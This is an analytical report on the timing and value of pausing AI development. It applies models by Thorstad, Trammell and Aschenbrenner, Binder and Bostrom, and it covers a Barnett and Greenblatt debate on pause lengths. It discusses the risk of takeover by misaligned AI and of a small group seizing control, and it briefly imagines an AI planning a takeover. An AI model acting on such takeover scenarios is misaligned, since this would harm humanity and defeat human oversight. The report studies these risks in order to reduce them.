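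In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that existential risk probably won't fall after the current dangerous period. People who think the present is very dangerous usually blame new technology. Future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support the enormous fall in risk the hypothesis requires, and he tests whether particular virtues would be enough. For instance, if nations became united enough to care about all of humanity, a country with 5% of the world's people would care about at most twenty times as many people as before. He considers that a real gain, but orders of magnitude too small. He also expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

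Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the total existential risk. Ord puts the chance of a natural existential catastrophe in the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all causes combined.

Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he objects to the version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. That version treats consumption as the source of danger, which makes sense for climate change, but the danger from engineered pathogens or rogue AI comes from advances in technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Thorstad notes that leading writers on existential risk advise against developing one. Real governments also don't behave like an ideal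 planner, because each country bears only part of the global risk and would rather let others pay to reduce it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to the criticism. It clearly is in one respect, since technology now raises the hazard directly. The worry about dangerous safety technology is harder to dismiss. By setting β above α, the model assumes that a richer society can always buy more safety than new technology takes away, and the asteroid example gives reason to doubt that. They answer that if the assumption is false, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to almost nothing, which would itself destroy civilisation. The pace of technology would then make no difference to total risk.

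So Thorstad's doubts do little to strengthen the case for delay. If he is right and the danger never passes, a temporary halt can't lower total risk either. Someone who gives the time of perils a one in ten chance should expect a ten-year standstill to raise total risk by a tenth as much as in the simulation, or less than 0.1 points, but should also expect a tenth of the benefits.

In a footnote, Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If safe superintelligence would do that, halting AI would keep the world exposed to those other risks for longer.

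### Choosing when to halt

Even if the first model is entirely correct, a halt of a given length adds less to H when the hazard is lower. In the example with three levels, a ten-year halt adds 0.05 to H at the first level and 0.2 at the second.

This matters a great deal if AI becomes dangerous quickly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. Gan takes the figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that half the hazard at each moment is state risk from models already in operation, and that the other half comes from building stronger ones and stops during a pause.

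The state hazard is about 0.0024 a month at the start of the period. A year's pause at that point adds 0.028 to H if safety research achieves nothing, and 0.018 if it continues at its usual rate. By the end of the period, the state hazard has risen to about 0.6 a month. A one-month pause then would add about twenty times as much hazard as a year's pause at the start, and would carry a 45% chance of catastrophe.

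Delay also helps less towards the end of development, because little hazard remains for better safety methods to reduce. With safety research at its usual rate, Gan finds that a pause lowers total risk if it begins before month 15.9 and raises it if it begins later. The exact month means little, because it depends on the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's modelling assumptions. Gan's main calculation also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months of development. If the danger continued, safety research would have more hazard left to reduce, and a later pause could still lower total risk.

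A government that wanted to halt at the best moment would have to recognise that moment in advance, and nobody can observe the hazard directly. Halting too early uses up time that might have been more useful later, but it adds little risk. Halting too late could be disastrous if the dangerous models stay in use. Governments could reduce that danger by requiring the most capable models to be switched off during the halt, which would return the hazard to a lower level.

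### Safety that keeps improving during a halt

In the first model, when technology stops advancing, so does work on vaccines, treaties and safety research. Hardly anyone proposes this for AI. A halt on training more capable models would still let legislators write laws and biologists develop vaccines, and most of its supporters want safety research to speed up.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are explicit that their result covers only a balanced change in everything that affects the hazard. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk by more than any change in the overall pace. They also give a counterexample to their own conclusion. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that depends only on the calendar:

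hazard = A × 1/(1 + t)²

The safety factor shrinks over time regardless of A, because it represents policies and tools that become more effective each year without help from the technology being sped up or slowed down. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2), which falls fast enough for H to be finite only if k is less than 1. Speeding up technology so that k rises from below 1 to above 1 therefore removes any chance of long-term survival.

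If t is in decades and the hazard starts at 10% per decade, then H = 0.1/(1 − k) for k below 1.

| Growth of technology (k) | Level after 90 years, relative to today | H | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 1.00 | 63.2% |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | 100% |

Permanent stagnation, which was fatal in the first model, is the safest option here. The hazard still falls every year because the safety factor keeps improving.

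A temporary halt also helps. Suppose k is 0.5 and technology stands still for the first decade, then grows as it otherwise would have, ten years late. The decade of the halt adds 0.05 to H and the years after it add 0.129, for a total of 0.179, compared with 0.2 without the halt. Total risk falls from 18.1% to 16.4%, because at every date the world has the same protection as it would have had otherwise but faces less dangerous technology.

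If the halt also freezes the safety factor, the hazard stays at 10% for the whole decade and nothing improves afterwards, so H rises to 0.3 and total risk to 25.9%. The ten-year halt can therefore make the world safer or considerably more dangerous, depending on whether protection stops improving along with technology. In this example, the halt leaves total risk unchanged if protection improves at about 71% of its normal pace.

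AI probably lies between these extremes. Governments can train inspectors and negotiate treaties without more capable AI, but they may need it to find weaknesses in critical software or speed up vaccine research. A halt that stopped all of this work would come closer to the first model.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not want their paper read as an argument against regulating dangerous technology. In the second model, growth lowers total risk mainly because it brings strict regulation sooner. They think some people might read the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) as rejecting severe restrictions on AI altogether, and they say their work does not support that view. They also warn that the effect of speed becomes ambiguous when the risk comes from developing a technology rather than having it.

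The second model's most important assumption is that governments respond to danger as well as the ideal planner would. If they do not, faster growth may bring less safety than the model predicts, or even raise total risk. The authors write that slower progress lowers total risk only if there is "a policy failure severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophes than even a conventional concern for the future would justify.

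Even competent, concerned governments can fail in this way. The ideal planner adjusts safety measures the moment technology changes, while real legislatures may need years to understand a new danger and agree on a response. If they take five years regardless of how fast AI advances, faster progress means AI becomes more capable before they respond. A slowdown would reduce how far AI advances in that time, provided legislators kept working during it.

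## Risk taken in a single step, and how long to wait before it

Step risk, sometimes called transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, so it does not build up during a delay. Waiting reduces it only if something improves in the meantime. According to the EA Forum's entry on state and step risk, there is therefore no general presumption for or against postponing a step, whereas state risk always gives some reason to hurry.

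The entry also suggests that most existential risk comes from steps, because most of it comes from human activity. This does not strictly follow, since people made nuclear weapons, but the risk of nuclear war accumulates for as long as the weapons exist. The claim is more plausible for superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom judged that the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

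### When the danger comes from the pace of progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of step risk covers dangers that come from developing technology rather than having it. Their examples, in slides from January 2025, are a virology lab working at the frontier and an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. Leaving precautions aside, the hazard rate is

hazard = c × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed of progress, and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed. If ζ is zero, speed has no effect on the hazard and the model reduces to pure state risk. If ζ is above zero, there is no hazard while technology stands still.

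Halving the pace doubles the time spent at each level and multiplies the hazard rate there by (1/2)^ζ. The cumulative hazard H is therefore multiplied by 2 × (1/2)^ζ. The table shows the effect on a world where, at the normal pace, H would be 0.3 and total risk would be 25.9%.

| ζ | H at half the pace | Total risk at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 45.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 34.6% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 25.9% |
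| 1.5 | 0.21 | 19.1% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 13.9% |

Suppose developing a technology requires a hundred risky experiments. If each carries the same risk however many others are under way, ζ is 1 and the total risk depends only on the number of experiments. This is Jones's "Russian roulette" case.

If experiments are more dangerous when run together than in sequence, ζ is above 1 and slowing down lowers total risk. Running them together could be more dangerous because researchers who run one experiment at a time can learn from a near miss before starting the next, or because several new AI systems released at once interact in ways nobody tested.

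If ζ is below 1, slowing down raises total risk. Suppose a pathogen could escape from a virology lab on any working day, and the risk that day hardly depends on how many experiments are running. Doing the same experiments in half the time leaves fewer days on which a pathogen could escape.

A temporary halt does not have the same effect as a slowdown. During a halt, the hazard is zero for any ζ above zero. But if progress then resumes at the old pace, the world crosses every remaining level as fast as it would have without the halt, and total risk is unchanged. Someone who thinks haste is the main danger should therefore prefer a lasting slowdown to a halt followed by a return to the old pace.

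With a permanent stop, the world never reaches the later levels and nobody runs the experiments that lead to them, so in this model it is always the safest course when ζ is above zero. When ζ is also below 1, going quickly is the next safest and going slowly is the least safe. Someone can therefore consistently oppose ever building superintelligence and also think that, if it is coming anyway, slower progress would increase the risk. In Jones's model, if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the best plan is to develop technology up to a certain level and then stop for good.

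Stopping for good is safe only if the world it preserves is safe. In the December 2025 version of their paper, which 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the trade-off between state risk and step risk can put an upper limit on the safest rate of growth. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year at any pace, while the step risk is 0.9% a year at today's pace and grows with the square of the speed. At v times today's pace, the amount of progress that now takes a year takes 1/v years and adds to H

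(0.1% + 0.9% × v²) / v = 0.1%/v + 0.9% × v

The total risk is 1.0% at today's pace. It is lowest at a third of that pace, where it is 0.6%. At a tenth of today's pace it is 1.09%, slightly worse than with no slowdown, because the world then spends ten years exposed to the state risk for each year's worth of progress.

### How precautions change the threshold

All this ignores the possibility that governments respond to faster progress by taking more precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner bring back the ideal planner from their second model, who gives up some consumption to reduce the hazard. Once the planner has begun making such sacrifices, a brief slowdown lowers total risk only if ζ is above

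1 + β/(γ − 1)

where β measures how well sacrifices reduce the hazard and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With their earlier values of 2 and 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. Before the planner starts making sacrifices, it stays at 1.

The threshold rises partly because one precaution can protect against several experiments at once. Suppose society has to halve its consumption for a year to halve the risk from an experiment. It must do this twice for two experiments in different years, but may have to do it only once if both take place in the same year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many labs are at work, but not for safety equipment that every lab needs. They acknowledge that their formula overemphasises the effect and call the model "in no sense a thorough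 study".

AI has precautions of both kinds. An international inspectorate could watch many developers at once, but someone has to test each new model separately. If testers are already short of time, releasing two models together is likely to make the tests worse, which would raise ζ.

### Binder's rule

The deployment of superintelligence may be less like a hundred small experiments than like one very large one. In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple rule for timing such a step when waiting has its own dangers. It requires three quantities:

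- launch risk, q: the probability that deploying superintelligence at a given time causes catastrophe
- background hazard, b: the yearly risk of catastrophe, from all causes, while nobody has deployed it
- rate of safety progress, k: the yearly proportional fall in q while deployment is postponed

Humanity comes through if it survives until the launch and the launch then goes well. If b is constant and the launch takes place after t years, the probability of this is

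chance of coming through = e^(−bt) × (1 − q)

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the rate b. If q falls at the rate k, the second factor grows at the rate kq/(1 − q). Waiting therefore helps as long as

kq/(1 − q) > b

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, which happens when

q = b/(b + k)

Bostrom states the same rule in words, writing that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Here, improvement means the proportional gain in 1 − q, the chance of a successful launch, rather than the proportional fall in q.

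With q at 20%, k at 10% and b at 0.1%, waiting another year removes about 2 percentage points of launch risk. It adds only about 0.08 points of background risk, because a background catastrophe changes the outcome only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have gone well. As q falls, each further year removes less launch risk and adds more background risk. The two effects are equal when q is about 1%, or about 9% if the background hazard is 1% a year.

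Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But following the rule can also mean waiting much longer than any of the slowdowns proposed in 2026. If q starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it takes about 30 years to reach 1%.

The best wait is longest when safety improves slowly, but not too slowly. Suppose the background hazard b is 0.1% a year, the risk of launching now q is 20%, and safety work reduces that launch risk at a yearly rate k. The best wait is then about 9 years if k is 50%, 30 years if k is 10%, and 79 years if k is 1%. If k is below 0.4%, launching at once is best, because waiting would add more background risk than safety work would remove.

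The rule compares launching now with launching slightly later, so it can mislead if safety progress comes in bursts. Suppose q stays at 20% for ten years, then a breakthrough cuts it to 5%. In each of the first nine years, waiting one more year looks pointless. But waiting for the breakthrough would lower total risk to 5.9%, even with a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

### A five-year delay

Suppose q is 20% today, b is 0.1% a year, and governments postpone the launch by five years. If k is 10%, q falls to 12.1%. The chance of surviving the wait is 99.5%, so

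total risk = 1 − 0.995 × (1 − 0.121) ≈ 12.6%

If k is zero, the five-year delay leaves q at 20% at launch, and the background hazard during those years raises total risk to 20.4%.

Success gains 7.4 points, while failure loses only 0.4. For the delay to break even, safety would have to improve by only about 0.4% a year, or by about 4.6% a year if the background hazard were 1%. Whether k is above zero in practice depends on how safety research works, and the rule cannot be used to determine that.

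| Years of delay | k = 10%, b = 0.1% | k = 0, b = 0.1% | k = 10%, b = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 20.8% | 16.2% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 21.6% | 20.3% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 23.9% | 39.4% |

In the first column, almost half of the possible reduction in total risk comes in the first five years, and extending the delay from 20 to 30 years lowers total risk by less than one percentage point. In the last column, total risk is lowest, at 16.0%, with a delay of about eight years, and a 20-year delay leaves it slightly higher than no delay would.

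The lowest achievable total risk from a given starting point depends only on the ratio of b to k. A world with k at 1% and b at 0.1% can also get total risk down to 16.0%, but only by waiting 79 years, which might be politically impossible.

### If a successful launch does not end the danger

Binder assumed that a successful launch puts humanity permanently out of danger. A well-behaved superintelligence might still leave some risks, such as war between countries that each have one, or a dictatorship that uses one to stay in power forever.

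Let R be the chance that humanity avoids every later catastrophe after a successful launch. The chance of survival is then e^(−bt) × (1 − q) × R. If R is 90% regardless of when the launch happens, total risk is higher, but the best time to launch stays the same. Total risk would be 28.0% with an immediate launch and 13.5% after a 30-year wait.

The best time to launch changes if waiting affects R. Suppose governments use the delay to agree on how to share control of superintelligence, and R grows by 1% of its current value each year. With b at 0.1%, the delay would then be worthwhile even if q never fell. If R instead shrank at that rate because international agreements were breaking down, the case for launching sooner would be stronger.

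Binder's model also includes no way to reach a secure state without superintelligence. If the background hazard never falls below some fixed positive level, a world that never launches is certain to suffer a catastrophe, so any launch is eventually better than none. When k is zero and b is constant, launching immediately is optimal in the model even if q is 99%.

That conclusion fails if the world could become safe by other means. If a world without superintelligence were as likely each year to become secure as to suffer a catastrophe, it would have a 50% chance of becoming secure first. Never launching would then be better than launching at any risk that is above 50% and will not fall. The case for accepting a very dangerous launch therefore depends on confidence that nothing else could make the world safe.

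Bostrom accepts that superintelligence might arrive through gradual advances and many separate deployments instead of a single launch, but he expects the main considerations to carry over. They probably do if the danger is concentrated in a few deployments. If every intermediate system stays in use and adds to the yearly hazard, part of the step risk becomes state risk, and b rises as development continues. Bostrom also warns that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. A delay at that point would add more risk than the same delay today.

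### If more than one actor can launch

The rule gives the best time for humanity as a whole, but a government or company may make the decision. Most governments and companies care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals, than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% when the risk to humanity is 0.1%. With k at 10%, it would be willing to launch when q is 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until q is 1%.

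Binder concluded from this that a new safety technique could raise total risk if it makes launching attractive to a self-interested actor while q is still too high for launching to be in humanity's interest.

Suppose q is 12% and falls by 10% a year. One government has a two-year lead, after which a cautious international project will take control of development. The government will not launch until q is 9%, which takes more than two years, so the project takes over first. The project waits until q is 1%, about 25 years from now, and total risk is 3.4%. Now suppose that someone publishes a technique today that cuts q from 12% to 8%. The government launches at once, and total risk is 8%, more than double what it would have been without the technique, even though the technique made superintelligence safer.

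This example depends on the cautious project. If the government could launch whenever it liked, then without the technique it would have waited about three years and launched at a 9% risk, for a total risk of 9.3%. The technique would have lowered that total to 8%. Binder's warning therefore applies when a safety technique changes who launches, or lets an impatient actor launch during a window that would otherwise have closed. The warning supports binding every capable actor to a delay more than keeping safety research secret.

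Rivals might also stop an impatient actor by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence in which states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI with preventive sabotage. It compares this system to the threat of mutual destruction that deters nuclear war. If it worked, no government could launch just because its own calculation favoured doing so. But sabotage between nuclear powers could lead to war, so a delay enforced this way might carry a higher background hazard than one everybody had agreed to.

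### If nobody knows the numbers

Estimates of b differ enormously. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes a remark in which Sam Altman presented waiting for an asteroid to hit as the alternative to making advanced AI go well. If natural disasters were the only other danger, b would be below one in 870,000 a year. With k at 10%, humanity should then wait until q was about one in 87,000, which would take almost a century from a starting point of 20%.

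The same essay quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who thought that without AI, humanity had at least a 50% chance of being dead or in severe decline within a hundred years. If all of that risk were existential catastrophe, b would be about 0.7% a year, and it would be best to launch after about 11 years, when q was 6.5%. But a civilisation can usually recover from severe decline, so this figure is too high for b as defined here. The economist Nicholas Stern's often-cited 0.1% a year, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as the present hazard in their simulation, falls between the two estimates.

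Doubt about k matters less for a short delay than one might expect. Suppose k in the five-year example is either 10% or zero. The delay lowers total risk on average if the chance that k is 10% is above about one in twenty. For a fixed 30-year delay, the threshold is about one in eight. Both thresholds assume that the people in charge learn nothing during the delay.

If decision-makers do learn during a delay, they need not choose its full length in advance. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* proposes pausing for perhaps one month, then extending the pause if that looks worthwhile. The leading country might be able to do this alone without losing its lead, and it would make each decision with newer evidence and better advice from AI systems. In the five-year example, a month with no improvement in safety would add less than 0.01 points to total risk. But one month may reveal little about whether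 safety work will succeed over several years.

Tests can also provide information about q. Bostrom simulates a decision-maker who does not know whether the launch risk of the first capable systems is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. A new test takes place each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the probability of failing it equals the risk at that moment. In this simulation, the best policy for people now alive is to launch early if the systems keep passing and wait longer if they keep failing. A decision-maker trying to reduce total risk would also have reason to respond to the results.

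A single pass is weak evidence. Suppose q is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, for an average of 20%. If a system passes one such test, its average risk is 16%. If it passes five independent tests, the average falls to 5.3%, even though the system itself is no safer. If it fails the first test, the average rises to 36%. But Bostrom points out that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

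## Whether added time makes AI safer

In the earlier example with a launch risk of 20%, a five-year delay lowers total risk as long as safety work cuts the launch risk by about 0.4% a year. That is a small reduction, but it still requires researchers to keep making progress during the delay, and whether they can do so depends on where their progress comes from.

### Time, access and effort

If safety research mostly needs years of thought, a delay helps whenever it happens, even if nobody builds a better model in the meantime, though it may not help quickly. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai discusses AI risks other than AI takeover, and thinks at least one will probably stay unacceptably high without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. For example, treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, which philosophers have tried to do for centuries. The way an AI-run economy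 works may also concentrate power in a few hands, and Dai allows that this problem may have no good solution. If Dai is right, a five-year delay would achieve little on such problems.

Research may instead depend on access to capable systems. Alignment researchers study today's models partly as stand-ins for stronger ones, which a halt keeps out of reach. In the strictest version of this view, researchers can learn a fixed set of lessons at each level of capability, and they learn them as soon as they reach it. A halt then delays both the lessons and the launch, without lowering the risk at launch. In a milder version, researchers still have more to learn from existing models, so during a halt they make good progress at first and then less each year.

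Finally, progress may depend on how many people and AI systems work on safety. A halt on training would free skilled staff and computing power, but someone would have to redirect them to safety work, which governments could require. Otherwise, companies with no new models to sell might cut their safety teams. Existing AI systems could keep working through a halt, so a delay of the same length would help more once they can do useful safety research.

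The table applies these assumptions to the same five-year delay, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year and safety work that normally cuts launch risk at a yearly rate k of 10%.

| What safety progress depends on | Launch risk after the halt | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of research | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| Access, with every lesson learned at once | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| Access, with a backlog (k halves each year) | 16.5% | 16.9% |
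| Effort, which the halt doubles (k = 20%) | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Effort, which the halt halves (k = 5%) | 15.6% | 16.0% |

The halt is useless only under the strictest version of the access view. If there is even a modest backlog of unlearned lessons, the halt lowers total risk by about three percentage points. The same five years can lower it by four times as much if governments use them to double the research effort.

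### A dispute over two years and five

In *Winning the power to lose*, Katja Grace (2025) argues that people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down will mostly share the same outcome, so what matters is which side has its facts right. In the comments, Matthew Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about one of those facts, how much a pause would reduce risk.

Barnett, who places himself on the accelerationist side, put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%, and was very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce it. He thought that effective safety research depends on building systems, using them and learning from what happens, and that a pause would interrupt this feedback loop. He added that the theoretical research associated with LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, had done almost nothing to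 make existing systems safe. He later said he expected even long, well-timed delays to reduce existential risk by a tiny amount at most, though he acknowledged that he had said little to justify this.

Greenblatt, by contrast, argued in two comments that added time would reduce risk. In one, he said that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI by around a half, or maybe a third. In the other, he said that a pause or slowdown of five years or less could "easily cut risk by a huge amount", and that a factor of two felt about right. He put the risk of takeover at about 30% if transformative AI is built, so halving it would remove about 15 percentage points.

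Greenblatt's pause would ideally begin once AI can automate all safety-relevant work. Developers would stop raising the general capability of their models but could keep deploying them, and might even make them cheaper and faster. He chose this moment because he thinks AI could go from automating AI research to far surpassing people in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. At that pace, researchers would have only a few months with the most relevant systems before having to hand alignment work over to AI. Without a pause, perhaps 7% of developers' effort would go to alignment in those months. With one, researchers might have two years with 70% of effort going to alignment, which he counts as ten times the time and ten times the effort.

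Together these increase the amount of work a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings, so the pause would halve the risk if each doubling cut it by only about 10%. That is a modest assumption, but the calculation gives no value to researchers' earlier work. If that work were worth ten times what they would do in the last few months without the pause, the pause would increase the total only tenfold. At the same 10% per doubling, the risk would fall by about 30%, close to the lower of Greenblatt's two figures.

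For Barnett to be right, even far less progress than this must be impossible. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a one-year pause lowers total risk if it removes more than about a fortieth of his 4% risk. He has to believe that an extra year of safety work would achieve less than that, which could be true if researchers learn almost nothing without new systems. Greenblatt's two-year pause breaks even if it removes about one two-hundredth of his 30% risk, so it could lower total risk even if most of the benefit he expects didn't appear.

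Most of the gap between 4% and 30% comes from counting different outcomes, and the two men are closer on extinction. Greenblatt put extinction caused by AI at around 6%, because he expected many takeovers to leave at least some people alive. In this report, a permanent loss of control is a catastrophe even if people survive it, so his 30% figure is more relevant.

Barnett also said that he put the probability of human extinction over the next 10,000 years substantially above 4%, for many reasons that a pause would barely affect. If he is right, even a successful pause would leave total risk high.

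### Whether feedback survives a pause

Computer security offers some support for Barnett. Makers of phones and game consoles can in principle keep out unauthorised software by refusing any program without a valid cryptographic signature. The mathematics is sound, but attackers keep finding mistakes in how manufacturers have implemented the system. Twenty more years of theoretical work would not have revealed most of those mistakes. If aligning AI is similar, developers will discover the important failures only by building and using new systems.

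The analogy has limits. Manufacturers can repair a console after a break-in, but nobody could repair anything after a catastrophe. Theory developed in advance also helped, since products without sound cryptography would have been far easier to attack. And if preparation were nearly useless in general, it would also be nearly useless to a fast-thinking AI planning a takeover, which would make superintelligence less dangerous.

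How much feedback a pause interrupts depends on what the pause stops. A ban on both training and deployment would end most of the feedback. Under Greenblatt's version, hundreds of millions of people could keep using existing models, and developers would keep finding and fixing faults in them. Developers would lose only what they could have learned from the next, more capable generation.

Greenblatt also replied that very fast progress would break the feedback loop by itself. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, developers would have no time to watch how one generation behaves before the next arrived, and their experience with weaker systems might no longer apply. He proposed that the pause last only as long as needed to put at least two and a half years between the automation of AI research and vastly superhuman AI. If progress already looked likely to take longer,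 there would be no pause.

Their main factual disagreement is therefore about how fast progress will be. Someone who expects slow progress would lose little by accepting Greenblatt's proposal, because the pause would probably never begin. But governments would have to forecast the speed of progress, and a mistaken forecast could lead them to pause needlessly or fail to pause when they should.

Greenblatt replied that hardly anyone in the field still relies on theory. Of the 32 top-rated LessWrong posts on AI from 2024, he counted none as theoretical research and about seven as empirical. Another commenter thought he had defined theoretical research too narrowly. More importantly, Greenblatt argued that doubts about work done in advance favour a late pause. If early research transfers poorly, a larger share of useful safety work has to happen once the powerful systems exist, so extra time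 at that stage is worth more.

Delay can also make a launch more dangerous. Greenblatt guessed that, even with the US government working hard on the problem, an outside shock such as a war or pandemic had around a 1% chance each year of disrupting the situation. Powerful AI might then arrive under worse governance. Suppose a five-year pause halves launch risk from 20% to 10%, but a shock would return it to 20%. The chance of a shock over five years is about 5%, so average launch risk is 10.5%, and the possibility of a shock cancels only a twentieth of the improvement.

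They also disagreed about power. Barnett feared that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would make the world much less free and dynamic. Greenblatt expected a well-timed slowdown to spread power more widely, because a sudden leap in AI would leave the public and other governments little time to stop a small group from seizing control. Both effects are plausible, and they matter for total risk because a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe even if the AI obeyed its owners.

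### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom combines time and access in one model, in which safety improves at different speeds as development proceeds. He doesn't sharply distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from superintelligence. Before AGI exists, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. He expects moderate progress in this period, and in his scenarios launch risk falls by 5% or 10% a year.

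Progress speeds up once developers have a system they could deploy but have not, because researchers can examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom calls this burst a "safety windfall". He sets the rate of progress at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the year after that. The rate then drops back to 5% or 10% a year for five years, since researchers have already solved the easier problems, and then to 2% a year indefinitely.

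At these rates, the launch risk falls by about 30% in the first 3.6 months. Before AGI, the same reduction would take about seven years if risk fell by 5% a year, or about three and a half years at 10%. Bostrom therefore concludes that a late pause improves safety more than an early one of equal length.

The next table compares the two, assuming a launch risk of 20%, a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and the 5% rate both before AGI and in the five-year period. The early pause comes before AGI, and developers launch as soon as a system is ready.

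| Length of pause | Total risk, early pause | Total risk, late pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 19.7% | 14.0% |
| 1.3 years | 18.8% | 10.6% |
| 5 years | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 years | 12.9% | 8.4% |

A late pause of 1.3 years reduces risk more than an early one of ten years. Bostrom's rates imply that a two-year late pause would halve launch risk, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. The agreement is not strong evidence, because both men were guessing. The advantage of a late pause depends entirely on the assumed windfall. If progress stayed at 5% a year throughout, a 1.3-year pause would leave total risk at 18.8% whether it came early or late.

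In the model, a late pause's advantage over an early one is temporary. Progress before AGI continues at 5% a year however long the period is, while late progress eventually slows to 2%, so an early pause removes more launch risk than a late one if both last longer than about 25 years. If early progress is 10% a year, the crossover comes after about 12 years. Both crossover estimates are likely too early, because early research would probably slow down too as researchers ran out of things to learn from weaker systems.

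### The pauses Bostrom recommends

The next table shows the best late pause that Bostrom calculates for several starting risks, in the scenarios with 5% progress before AGI. Each starting risk is the chance of catastrophe if AGI were launched today, so the risk is already lower by the time a more distant AGI arrives.

| Time until AGI | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
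| Available now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few delay lengths keep appearing because they mark when progress slows. It is often worth waiting until a period of fast progress ends, but not into the slower period that follows. With a starting risk of 1%, he recommends launching as soon as possible in every scenario.

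These pauses are short partly because Bostrom is maximising the expected quality and length of life of people now alive, many of whom die while they wait. Someone who cared only about total risk would wait longer. With AGI available now and a launch risk of 20%, Binder's rule for timing a launch gives a pause of about 33 years. But most of that wait lowers total risk very little, from 10.6% after 1.3 years to 8.7% after 6.3 years and 7.8% after 33.

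The choice of measure matters much more for what should happen before AGI. When Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up early development, the best plan in many scenarios is to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause. If AGI would normally take 20 years and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to reach it immediately and launch it 1.3 years later. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, total risk under this plan is 10.6%. Taking the full 20 years and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers it to 5.8%, because slow safety progress still adds up over two decades.

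A year of delay late in AI development can be worth more than an early one, but early years still have value. Anyone trying to minimise total risk would want both. The case for hurrying towards AGI rests on the lives lost by waiting, or on a belief that the world can delay only for a limited time and should save that time for the end.

### Whether anyone could use the late period

A company ahead of its rivals might be able to pause alone, using part of its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he noted early in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. At his rate for the first 3.6 months, each month of waiting removes about a tenth of the remaining launch risk, so a one-month lead could reduce a 20% risk to about 18%. That gain would be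 lost if a less careful rival launched first at the end of the month.

Bostrom suggests that two countries that are equally advanced in AI could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. That would be fairly easy to verify, but it conflicts with the reason for pausing late, which is that safety research is supposed to be especially productive once researchers have access to the new system. They need computing power to run the system, test it and use it to work on safety problems, and they would lose much of that access if the largest centres were idle. An agreement that let the centres do safety research would be more useful, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from capabilities research, which often uses the same methods.

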